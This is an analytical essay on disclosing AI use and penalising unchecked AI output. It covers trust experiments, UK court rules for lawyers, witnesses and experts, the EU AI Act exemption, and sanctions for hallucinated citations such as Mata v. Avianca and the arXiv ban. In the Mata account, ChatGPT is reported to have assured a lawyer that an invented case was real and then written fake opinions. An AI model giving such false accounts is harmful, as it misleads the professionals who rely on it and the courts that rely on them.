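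How much a notice of AI use should change readers' trust depends on how common AI use is. Suppose that 10 per cent of reports drafted with AI contain a serious error, and 4 per cent of other reports do. If a fifth of all reports use AI, a reader with no other information should put the chance of a serious error at 5.2 per cent, and a notice that AI drafted the report nearly doubles that to 10 per cent. If 95 per cent of reports use AI, the reader should already expect 9.7 per cent, so the notice makes almost no difference. A truthful assurance that nobody used AI would then be more informative, because it would lower the estimate to 4 per cent.

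Some professions may be close to that point. The Civil Justice Council cites a 2025 survey by the training company Bond Solon, in which only 20 per cent of 525 expert witnesses had used AI in that role. But the council also warned that it might soon be hard to tell when and how lawyers had used AI, because ordinary legal software increasingly includes it. A co-chair of a working group for the Michigan Courts (2024) had already doubted disclosure rules for that reason, and because they are hard to enforce. A judge usually learns that a lawyer used AI only if the lawyer admits it or makes an obvious mistake.

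Another worry is that people will treat the notice as a disclaimer. In 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked volunteers to estimate the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. When these advisers had to disclose this, they gave even more inflated advice, and the volunteers didn't discount it enough. The experiment was about conflicts of interest, so it doesn't show that people who disclose their use of AI check their work less. But an analyst who has put "AI-assisted" on a report's cover could easily feel that the client now knows the risk and has accepted it.

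### What readers do with the information

In *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants and found that people trusted those who disclosed AI use less than those who said nothing. Trust fell by about 16 per cent when a professor disclosed using AI for grading, 18 per cent when a company disclosed it to investors, and 20 per cent when a graphic designer told clients. It still fell when the disclosure was worded differently or made compulsory. The drop was smaller among people who liked technology and thought it accurate. Schilke and Reimann attribute the drop to legitimacy, because people saw the use of AI as falling short of how the work ought to be done.

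People lost even more trust in users when somebody else exposed their AI use. This gives users a reason to disclose it, but not always a sufficient one. If exposure reduces trust by twice as much as disclosure does, someone who cares only about being trusted does better to stay silent whenever the chance of exposure is below one half. A compulsory rule at least keeps honest consultants from being at a disadvantage to their competitors, if the competitors obey it.

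A loss of trust could be healthy if it made readers more careful about the right things. The evidence on this is mixed and comes mostly from news. *"Or They Could Just Not Use It?"* (Toff and Simon, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,483 Americans, in which readers considered news labelled as AI-generated less trustworthy but did not rate the articles as less accurate or less fair. Showing the list of sources behind an article largely removed the loss of trust. This is encouraging for the laboratory report if its sources are real, but a list containing a fabricated source, such as reference 12, might reassure readers just as well.

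Altay and Gilardi reported a similar penalty in 2024, in two experiments with 4,976 people in Britain and the United States. Participants rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. The label seems to have made readers more doubtful without changing how well they told true headlines from false ones. Participants tended to assume that an AI had done all the work. The penalty disappeared when the label came with an explanation that the AI had played only a minor part.

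For longer arguments, a label may not change how much the text persuades readers. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. They told some participants that an AI had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing. The messages shifted opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average. More than nine in ten participants believed the label they saw, but the labels did not significantly change how much the message persuaded them or how accurate they thought it was.

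So the hospital group might think less of the firm for using an agent and still believe the 20 per cent saving, which would penalise the firm for its honesty without protecting the client. But participants in these experiments had little at stake. A client about to reorganise its laboratories has more at stake, and it can ask for the log or pay a specialist to look for missing studies. It is more likely to do so if it knows how the firm produced the report.

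### Three rules for court documents

The Civil Justice Council's final report, published on 29 October 2026, recommends treating lawyers, witnesses and experts differently, according to what makes each one's documents worth reading. The committee that writes the civil procedure rules would have to put the recommendations into effect. Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* and Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts “should have to declare AI use” to court* (2026) describe them in detail.

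| Document | Proposal in February 2026 | Recommendation in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statements of case and skeleton arguments | No declaration if a named lawyer takes responsibility | The same |
| Evidence from witnesses of fact | For trial statements, the lawyer declares that AI did not generate, alter or rephrase the content | The witness declares that AI did not generate or influence the substance |
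| Expert reports | The expert explains all but clerical uses of AI and names the tools | The expert declares any AI that generated or influenced the substance, in enough detail for others to test the evidence |

A statement of case sets out a claim or a defence, and a skeleton argument outlines what a lawyer will argue in court. The strength of an argument doesn't depend on who thought of it. A judge can look up the cases and follow the reasoning, and the lawyer on the other side has a strong motive to look for cases against it. The named lawyer also owes professional duties to the court. The council therefore saw no need for a declaration that AI was used, and feared that one would raise further questions and cause delays.

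Ian Jeffery, chief executive of the Law Society, which represents solicitors, disagreed. He argued in the New Law Journal that training and good governance should work alongside "new rules on transparency". A judge who knew that AI had drafted a skeleton argument might well look up its citations sooner. But a lawyer who carelessly leaves citations unchecked may also fail to declare the use of AI, and the judge can look up a doubtful case with or without a declaration. The council's position seems right for documents that an opponent will attack, though the hospital group has no opponent to do this for it.

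A witness's evidence is different because its value lies in the witness's own memory, and there may be nothing else to check it against. Suppose a nurse remembers that urgent results "sometimes seemed slow" after a merger, and an AI changes this to "results were consistently delayed". The new sentence might be true, but it is not what the nurse remembers, and telling the court about the AI would not bring back the original words. The council therefore wants witnesses to confirm that AI did not change the substance of their evidence, which is closer to a ban on altered evidence than to a disclosure of AI use. According to Legal Futures, the working group stressed that its focus was on "the result of such use, not on the use itself", so a witness could still dictate a statement to transcription software.

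AI may properly contribute to an expert witness's opinion. A radiologist could use a model to measure tumours in thousands of scans, for instance, as long as the other side can question the method. The danger comes when the expert does not disclose the model. The council mentions *Kohls v Ellison*, an American case in which an expert on misinformation used AI to draft a declaration that cited nonexistent articles. Secrecy can also be unfair to experts who admit using AI, because they face questions that less candid rivals avoid.

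Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, who helped lead the working group, told a conference of expert witnesses in November that the main risk was "the erosion of independent judgment". As So (2026) reports in *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use*, Smith expects an expert's declaration to cover the method and why AI was appropriate for it. She also advised experts to tell their solicitors about any intended use of AI before they start. A consulting firm could do the same for its clients, who could then refuse or ask for more checks while plans are still easy to change.

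### How the proposals changed

The council dropped or narrowed several of its February ideas. It had proposed that experts always name their AI tools, but Smith now expects this only in exceptional cases. The interim report had already raised the concern that naming tools might make readers think responsibility had moved from the lawyer to the software. The final report rejects a general duty on lawyers to name their AI tools. It also rejects a requirement for parties to ask the court's permission before using AI to prepare material, as Carolino (2026) explains in *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings*. In February, the council had thought that a rule letting parties apply for permission might help.

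Naming the tool is more clearly useful for some tasks than for others. The February paper suggested allowing machine translations of witness statements if the party identified a publicly available tool, so that opponents could translate the original with it themselves. Nobody can check an expert's judgement that way. Rerunning the laboratory agent wouldn't be much of a check either, because it might well produce a different report.

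The biggest change for witnesses since February is that, in Carolino's account of the final report, they make the declaration instead of the lawyer. Solicitors usually prepare these statements, so a witness may have to vouch for the effects of software they have never seen. However, the witness can compare the finished text with their own memory, which a lawyer cannot do. It would probably be safest for the lawyer to explain what the software did before the witness signs.

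The wording also became broader. The February version listed altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting and rephrasing a witness's evidence, while the October version covers any AI that "influenced" the substance. Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reports that lawyers don't know how far this extends. Even routine preparation and research might count. If a solicitor uses AI to find gaps in a chronology and then asks the witness about them, the answers may be entirely the witness's own, but the AI has influenced which memories the statement contains.

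AI can also affect a witness without being used to write their statement. *UK trial halts over witness' AI use* (So, 2026) describes a trial that stopped after it emerged that the complainant had prepared for court with AI-generated documents. Rehearsing with such documents may change the answers a witness gives in court, even if they wrote their earlier statement themselves, and a declaration about the statement would not reveal this.

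Disclosure also does not make weak expert evidence stronger. In *Cornwall Council v M*, a 2026 family case, an independent social worker used Microsoft Copilot to help produce assessments of a parent and of relatives who might care for a child. According to So, the judge found that AI had influenced a significant part of the report and could not give the evidence much weight. Even if the social worker had disclosed the use of Copilot at the start, the judge would still have had to work out which opinions were the social worker's own.

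### The European exemption for reviewed text

European Union law also allows accountability to replace disclosure. Under Article 50(4) of the AI Act, an organisation that uses AI to generate or alter text published to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that it did so. Disclosure is not required if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company also holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Deepfakes must be labelled even if an editor has approved them.

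The duty applies from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). Independent experts wrote the accompanying code, which the Commission published on 10 June (Munch, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, 2026). The code is voluntary, but Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026) predicts that it will become an important reference point for showing compliance.

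The rule doesn't cover the laboratory report as long as it stays between the firm and its client. If a public hospital group in an EU country published the report to justify a merger, the rule would probably apply, but the group could avoid a label by having someone review the report and taking editorial responsibility for it. The Act doesn't define how thorough the review must be, so ten minutes of skimming might be enough to avoid the label, even though reference 12 would still be in the report.

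The main weakness of the exemption is that a reader who sees no label can't tell whether a person wrote the text, a person carefully reviewed an AI's draft, or the publisher ignored the law. An English skeleton argument also carries no label under the council's proposals, but it names a lawyer whom the court can question. The European exemption would be more convincing if publishers who relied on it kept a record of who reviewed each text and when. An early draft of the code, from December 2025, proposed something similar.

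The exemption still has a sensible purpose. Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes final voluntary ‘Code of Practice’* (2026) describes the aim as reducing the risks of deception and manipulation. If a newspaper uses AI to shorten an article and an editor then compares the result with the original, the newspaper is hardly deceiving anyone. If it had to label the article, readers would probably assume an AI had written the whole thing, as Altay and Gilardi's participants did.

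### What newsrooms promise

Some news organisations promise more than European law requires. The BBC's guidance on AI calls for active human oversight wherever AI helps to create, present or distribute content. It also calls for transparency with audiences, which may include explaining how and why the BBC used AI. In June 2025, the BBC announced a trial of AI-written bullet-point summaries for longer news articles. Journalists generate each summary with an approved prompt and edit it before publication, and the BBC promised to tell readers that AI was used. Article 50(4) would probably not require such a notice, because journalists edit the summaries and the BBC has editorial responsibility for them.

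The Associated Press, an American news agency, put more emphasis on the writer's duty in its standards of August 2023. Its journalists must treat anything a generative AI tool produces as "unvetted source material" and check it as they would a tip from a stranger. This rule protects readers more directly than a label does because it requires someone to check the material, though it doesn't show readers whether AI was used in a particular story.

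Disclosure within an organisation, or between suppliers, can matter as much as disclosure to readers. In May 2025, the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer reading list with 15 titles, ten of which did not exist. The list came from an outside supplier, and the freelance writer had used AI without telling the supplier or the newspaper. A label in the newspaper would not have corrected the list. But if the writer had told the supplier, an editor there would have had a good reason to look up the titles, which takes a few minutes. The analyst should tell the supervisor about using AI for the same reason.

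### What the laboratory report could say

A report to a client is more like expert evidence than a skeleton argument. No rival firm will examine the laboratory report for errors, so the hospital group needs enough detail to have someone else check the work. "We used AI responsibly" doesn't provide that detail. A more useful statement would be: "An AI agent searched for studies, wrote the first draft of sections 2 to 5 and formatted the references. Our supervisor compared all 40 references with their sources. Nobody searched separately for studies that the agent missed."

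Saying what the AI did keeps readers from assuming that it did everything, though Schilke and Reimann's results suggest that the firm may still lose some trust. The firm should describe each use that could have changed the substance, including formatting the references, since Deloitte traced its false citations to that stage. It can leave out spell-checking, which the Civil Justice Council treats as administrative. Listing every trivial use would make the statement longer and probably less often read.

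The supervisor's name should appear beside the description of the checks, so that nobody thinks the agent is responsible for them. The firm can keep the agent's name and version in its records and promise to supply them on request. If the developer later reports a fault, the firm can search its records and contact every client whose report might contain the error, including clients who never asked which agent it had used.

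## Penalties for unchecked work

A firm that searches its records may find a false reference in an old report before the client does. If it admits the error, it may have to return part of the fee, as Deloitte did in Australia. If it says nothing and the client finds out, the penalty will probably be heavier because the firm also concealed the error.

A person can be penalized for carelessness, for the error itself no matter how careful they were (strict responsibility), or for concealment. Suppose three supervisors each sign a report that cites a non-existent article. Ana looked the article up, but the library database contained a bogus entry for it. Ben and Carla looked nothing up, and Carla also told the client that a typist had garbled the title. A rule against carelessness punishes Ben and Carla. Strict responsibility also punishes Ana, because her report was wrong. A rule against concealment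 punishes only Carla, or punishes her more than Ben.

### Lawyers who cited invented cases

The best-known penalty came in *Mata v. Avianca*, which a federal court in New York decided in June 2023. A passenger had sued the airline over an injury, and one of the passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT to look for precedents. That lawyer was not admitted to practise in the federal court, so a colleague signed the brief, without reading the cases. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of court decisions, reports that at least six of the cases did not exist. The lawyer who found them had asked ChatGPT whether one was real and got the answer yes. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the cases, the passenger's two lawyers stood by them and filed supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

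In *Mata*, Judge Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000. He also ordered them to write to their client and to every real judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. Federal courts in New York require a finding of bad faith when a judge considers a penalty without a request from the other side, as Castel did. He found bad faith in the lawyers' "conscious avoidance" and their misleading statements to the court. The fine was mostly for concealment, although people often cite *Mata* as a warning to check citations.

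The leading English case is *Ayinde* (2025). A barrister acting for a homeless client against a London council cited five cases that did not exist. When the council complained, the law centre that had hired the barrister dismissed the problem as minor citation errors. The first judge ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay £2,000 each towards the council's costs. English courts can make these "wasted costs" orders for negligence alone.

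Two senior judges then considered whether the barrister, who denied using AI, was also in contempt of court. They concluded that the barrister had either invented the cases deliberately or used AI and lied about it, which was enough to justify contempt proceedings. They decided not to start proceedings, partly because the barrister was very junior and may have had poor supervision, and referred the barrister to the profession's regulator.

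The judges heard *Ayinde* together with a case in which a solicitor had relied on his client's AI-assisted research. Of the 45 cases cited, 18 did not exist. Because the solicitor had not known this, the judges did not think contempt proceedings were justified, but they referred him to his regulator too. They warned that courts would in future ask whether heads of chambers and managing partners had done enough to prevent such errors. A penalty on the signatory alone would not reach these people, who set the deadlines.

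*Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026) explains why the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi fined a lawyer, Heather Hersh, $2,500. Hersh was appealing against penalties that a lower court had imposed on a colleague for suing without investigating the client's claims. Her brief contained 16 invented quotations, several of them about when courts may punish lawyers, and five serious misstatements of law or fact. It cited one real case as having reversed a penalty when the court in that case had upheld it.

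Hersh first told the court that she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases. The judges checked the summaries on the free legal websites she named and found none of the quotations. She admitted using AI only when they asked her directly, and said she had used it only to organise her arguments and split up long paragraphs. The judges did not believe this account. Elrod wrote that Hersh would probably have received a lesser penalty if she had been more forthcoming. According to the order, a warning can be enough for an unintentional first offence if the lawyer has already apologised.

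Vaquill AI (2026), a legal data company, describes other American orders that follow this pattern. A Colorado lawyer noticed invented cases before a hearing, said nothing, and then blamed an intern. The lawyer was suspended for a year and a day and had to serve 90 days of it. In June 2026, another federal appeals court fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. It said it might have been more lenient if they had disclosed their use of AI when they asked to correct their filing.

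Lawyers can be punished for AI errors even if they admit them. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* describes a court that sanctioned a lawyer although she admitted that ChatGPT had invented seven citations and said she had not meant to misrepresent the law.

Courts have also been unsympathetic to lawyers who trusted a specialist tool. In *Farris*, a 2026 case, the invented material came from a major legal publisher's product, and the court said the risk remains even with tools from trusted providers. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17 to 33 per cent in legal research systems that search real sources. Those systems are now out of date, but a lawyer can still look up a case in minutes, whichever product it came from.

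Some people may not realise that they are relying on AI. In autumn 2026, a senior crown prosecutor in England cited a case that did not exist. The Guardian understood that the citation came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search (quoted in guestposter, 2026, *AI 'hallucinations' in court?*). Two High Court judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory". A prosecutor who didn't notice that the answer was AI-generated may not have known to be suspicious, but still had a duty to read the case before relying on it.

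### People without lawyers

Most people whom courts catch citing invented cases are representing themselves. By Vaquill AI's count of Charlotin's data, they account for 885 of 1,492 American entries (59 per cent). In Britain, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) lists 100 confirmed or suspected incidents, of which 64 involved people representing themselves and 18 involved lawyers or law firms.

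Courts differ widely in how they treat people without lawyers who cite invented cases. In 2023, a British tax tribunal found that Felicity Harber, who was appealing against a penalty, had cited nine invented decisions. It accepted that she had not known they were false or how to check them, and she lost her appeal for other reasons. The same year, a court in Maine dismissed the complaint of someone who had cited two invented cases, and ordered them to pay the other side's legal fees. By September 2026, an English tribunal was warning that people without lawyers must verify their citations too.

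This seems fair when the question is whether a case exists. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free tool from the Free Law Project, an American non-profit, that looks up a case by its citation. Anyone can use it if they know that AI can invent cases and that the tool exists. A court could state both facts on the form people fill in to file a claim.

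People without legal training find it much harder to judge whether a real case supports an argument, and many of them use AI because they can't afford a lawyer. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, quoted by Willison (2025), calls it a scandal that free or cheap AI tools have betrayed so many of them. It would be reasonable to expect everyone to look up the cases they cite, but only lawyers to interpret them correctly. Anyone who lies about an invented case deserves a penalty, since avoiding the lie takes no legal training.

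### What the number of cases measures

Vaquill AI reports that Charlotin's database contained 2,184 cases by 10 October 2026, and *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) puts the total at 2,334 by late November. The database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, and a few in which AI use was only alleged. Some entries record a warning and no penalty. Vaquill AI counts a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 American entries that involve a lawyer.

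Calculating an error rate would also require the number of filings that people prepared with AI, which nobody knows. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* found signs of AI-assisted drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints it examined from Santa Clara County, California, up from almost none in 2022. But it also found that a detector could flag anywhere from 10 to 98 per cent of the same complaints, depending on its settings.

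The number of recorded cases can rise while AI-assisted work becomes more reliable. If lawyers file 1,000 AI-assisted briefs in one year and 10 contain invented cases, the rate is 1 per cent. If they file 5,000 the next year and 20 contain invented cases, the number of bad briefs has doubled but the rate has fallen to 0.4 per cent. The database also misses invented cases that neither the judge nor the other side noticed, and those that a judge noticed but did not write about.

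The count of hallucination cases has fallen since the judges in *Fletcher* said the problem was "getting worse". Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by 23 November, a pace that would bring the last quarter to about 200. The fall may shrink as more decisions come to light. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, and at most 117 of those date from the current quarter, so at least 33 are from earlier ones.

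Charlotin concludes that hallucinations are not a major problem for the courts. He may be right, but that depends partly on how many invented cases nobody noticed.

### arXiv's one-year ban

In May 2026, arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before peer review, announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a language model's output. 404 Media quotes the announcement by Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the site's computer science section. His examples include hallucinated references and leftover chatbot comments, such as a note to replace a table's figures with real ones from the experiments.

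Authors can appeal. Those who serve the ban may then post a paper only after a reputable peer-reviewed journal or conference has accepted it. As Dietterich worded it, this condition has no end date, so it could be harsher than the ban. Researchers use arXiv largely to publish results months before a journal does, which this condition prevents.

The rule is meant to punish carelessness, but it treats hallucinated references as proof, which brings it close to strict responsibility. Ana, who looked up the article and found a bogus database entry, would have the same false reference in her paper as Ben. She would need to appeal, and her best evidence would be a record of what she searched and found.

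| Rule | What is enough for a penalty | Effect of concealment |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata*, where the judge acted on his own initiative | Bad faith | Helped to prove the bad faith |
| *Fletcher* | Carelessness | A heavier penalty |
| English wasted costs | Negligence | Can make the conduct improper as well |
| English contempt of court | Knowingly misleading the court, or having no honest belief in what one tells it | Often part of the offence |
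| Florida's rule on signatures, read literally | Any false citation, though a penalty is discretionary | Judges can take it into account |
| arXiv's ban | Clear signs that nobody checked AI output | Not part of the stated test |
| A consultant's guarantee that every source exists | Any false source | May add a claim for deception |

A letter to The Lancet published the same month suggests why a scientific website might want a severe rule. Maxim Topaz and colleagues audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers from 2023 to early 2026. According to the letter, as reproduced in beSpacific's *Fabricated citations*, one paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference in 2023. The share rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the period of 2026 up to mid-February.

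The audit used an automated system to look for each reference in several databases. Three reviewers checked a sample of 500 of its decisions and found that 91 per cent of the references it had flagged as fabricated were fabricated. False alarms could explain a tenfold rise only if they had become far more common. The researchers did not measure how many fabrications the system missed, so the true rates could be higher.

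A fabricated reference doesn't prove that anyone used AI. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that Topaz and colleagues also list deliberate misconduct and paper mills, businesses that sell fake research, as possible causes. But both existed before 2023, and the steep rise since then fits the spread of language models better.

### What one false reference proves

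Dietterich argues that if the authors plainly didn't check the AI's output, "we can't trust anything in the paper". Readers can't watch an experiment, so they rely on the authors' care, and the reference list is one of the few places where they can see it. An author who didn't look up a cited article may not have checked the data either.

The strength of this evidence depends on how many authors check their references. If a paper has 40 references, each with a 2 per cent chance of being fabricated, and nobody checks them, there is a 55 per cent chance that at least one is fabricated. If someone looks up all 40 and catches 90 per cent of the fabrications, the chance that at least one remains is 8 per cent. When half of all authors check, a paper with at least one fabrication has about an 88 per cent chance of coming from authors who didn't. If 90 per cent of authors check, that chance is only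 44 per cent, so a moderator who banned everyone who submitted such a paper would more often than not be punishing people who had checked.

Two fabricated references are much stronger evidence than one that the authors did not check. Assuming that fabrications occur independently, a paper with two or more has about an 88 per cent chance of coming from authors who did not check, even if 90 per cent of authors do. But most papers with fabricated references seem to have only one. Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 fabrications in 2,810 papers, so at least 1,574 of the papers (56 per cent) had exactly one.

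A leftover chatbot comment is stronger evidence of unchecked work than a single false reference, because anyone who read the passage would have seen it. But it shows only that nobody read that passage in its final form. One co-author might have checked the whole paper before another pasted in a new table. It would be fairer to ban authors immediately for such a comment or for several false references, and to ask them for an explanation when there is only one false reference.

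### Whether every co-author should be punished

Dietterich's announcement holds "the author(s)" responsible for errors in AI output, which seems to include everyone on the byline. If one of a paper's five authors asks a chatbot to complete the reference list on the last evening, both that author and a statistician who spent six months on the data and never saw the list could receive a one-year penalty.

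There are practical reasons for penalizing all of a paper's authors alike. The website's moderators can't investigate who did what, and authors could otherwise agree to blame whoever had the least to lose. A shared penalty also gives the statistician a reason to ask, before the paper goes out, who has checked the references. Medical journals, at least, already require each author to accept accountability for the whole paper.

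However, accepting accountability for a paper gives someone a reason to help correct it, but doesn't make them careless. If the statistician asked who had checked the references and got an honest-sounding answer, it is hard to see what else they should have done. The penalty also harms some people more than others. A professor with 200 publications can wait a year, but the same ban could end the career of a doctoral student who needs a paper online before applying for jobs.

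Researchers who co-author many papers run a real risk of having their name on one with a fabricated reference, even if they choose their colleagues with ordinary care. Topaz and colleagues found such references in one in 277 biomedical papers. At that rate, someone who co-authors ten papers a year has about a 3.5 per cent chance each year of having their name on at least one affected paper, and roughly a two in three chance over a 30-year career.

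Courts are more selective because they can question people. In *Fletcher*, only Hersh had signed the brief, and only she paid the fine. Bloomberg Law's *Patent Lawyers Sanctioned for AI-Made Errors in Overstock Suit* (2026) reports that a Kansas judge sanctioned several lawyers for signing the same filings, which contained invented material. Each had certified the filings to the court. A scientific website could similarly require one or two named authors to confirm at submission that they had looked up every reference. If the confirmation was false, it could ban those authors and require the others only to help correct the paper.

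### Errors that are easy to see

A moderator can spot all of Dietterich's examples on the page. An author can avoid the ban without reading any sources, by running a program that deletes dead references and searching for leftover chatbot phrases. The paper would look more carefully prepared but be no more reliable. Topaz and colleagues' measure has the same limitation, because it would count a real article as a good reference even if the article didn't support the claim it was cited for.

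Elrod notes that AI mistakes in legal work now often appear as false quotations or false statements of law attached to real cases. Hicks describes tests by Harvey, a legal AI company, in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points needlessly, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that other courts had since set aside. Confirming that each cited case exists would catch none of these errors. A bad concession is especially unlikely to lead to a penalty, because the opponent benefits from it and the judge has no reason to complain.

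Penalizing visible errors can even encourage people to hide the rest. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, described by Vaquill AI, lawyers responded to a complaint by deleting the invented cases from their filing but keeping the legal claims those cases had supposedly supported. The court called this a cover-up. The penalties and legal fees came to more than $110,000, the largest total involving a lawyer among the American entries.

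It still makes sense to punish visible errors, as long as a clean reference list doesn't count as proof of good work. In *Fletcher*, the judges compared the brief with the cases it cited and found misstatements that no citation checker would have flagged. That took a great deal of work, so courts can only do it for a few filings. Obvious errors are a sensible way to choose which, because they give judges a good reason to look for hidden ones.

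The hospital group could use the same approach. Finding that reference 12 doesn't exist would justify paying someone to read the source behind the 20 per cent saving.

### Whether penalties deter

For most lawyers, the fine alone is a weak reason to check citations. Vaquill AI puts the median at $3,000 among the American entries in which a lawyer had to pay something, including awards of the other side's legal fees. If looking up 30 citations takes an hour and a half, at $300 an hour, skipping the check saves $450. The fine outweighs that saving only if skipping the check carries more than a 15 per cent chance of a fine, and the real chance is almost certainly much lower. But a public order naming the lawyer can also drive away clients and raise insurance premiums. If all of that costs $100,000, a chance of one in 200 is enough to make the check worthwhile.

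Criminologists generally find that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the size of the penalty. By that measure, deterrence is weaker in science than in the courts, where an opponent has a strong incentive to look for invented cases. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4 per cent of the papers his team had flagged remained uncorrected, which would mean that journals had acted on only about 45 of them. Journals can be slow, so more corrections may follow, but at that rate authors have little to fear. Checking every reference automatically at submission would probably be a stronger deterrent than doubling the length of a ban.

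Some lawyers repeat the offence after a warning. In June 2025, a judge in another case found that Hersh had acted recklessly but did not fine her. About three months later, she filed her brief in *Fletcher*. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* reports that an Alabama lawyer who had cited a made-up precedent promised that it would not happen again, then apparently did it again. These examples show that warnings sometimes fail, but not how often, because lawyers who were deterred by a warning do not appear in a second case.

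Charlotin attributes the fall in cases during 2026 largely to better AI models and tools, but fear of penalties could also have caused it by making lawyers check their work. Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves could help separate the two explanations. Better tools help both groups, but only lawyers face professional discipline, so a steeper fall among lawyers would suggest that penalties work. The yearly totals are too coarse to show whether this happened. American entries involving lawyers rose from 207 in 2025 to 361 in the first nine months or so of 2026, but lawyers' use of AI was probably growing too.

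Penalties can only affect choices that people know they are making. Ben knows whether he has looked up a reference, so the threat of a fine may persuade him to do it. The threat will have less effect on a tired supervisor who opens the right page, misreads it and thinks the check is done. Strict responsibility adds little in such cases unless it falls on the firm, which can allow more time or add a second reader.

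Heavier penalties for concealment may not persuade people to admit errors if admitting them is also expensive. In *Kattom v. Bondi* (2026), a lawyer who said he had corrected his errors as soon as he discovered them asked the court to limit his penalty to $1,000. Suppose courts usually charged that amount for an admitted error and $2,500, as in *Fletcher*, for evasion. A lawyer who noticed an invented case before anyone else did, and who cared only about money, would do better to stay silent whenever the chance of discovery was below 40 per cent. Suspensions make silence riskier, but it would be simpler to waive the penalty for anyone who corrects an error before somebody complains, and charge only for any costs the error has already caused.

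If a supervisor at a consulting firm finds a false reference in a report sent last month and tells the client the same day, the firm should treat the disclosure as a correction and find out how the error got through review. It can reserve dismissal for a supervisor who knew about the reference and said nothing.
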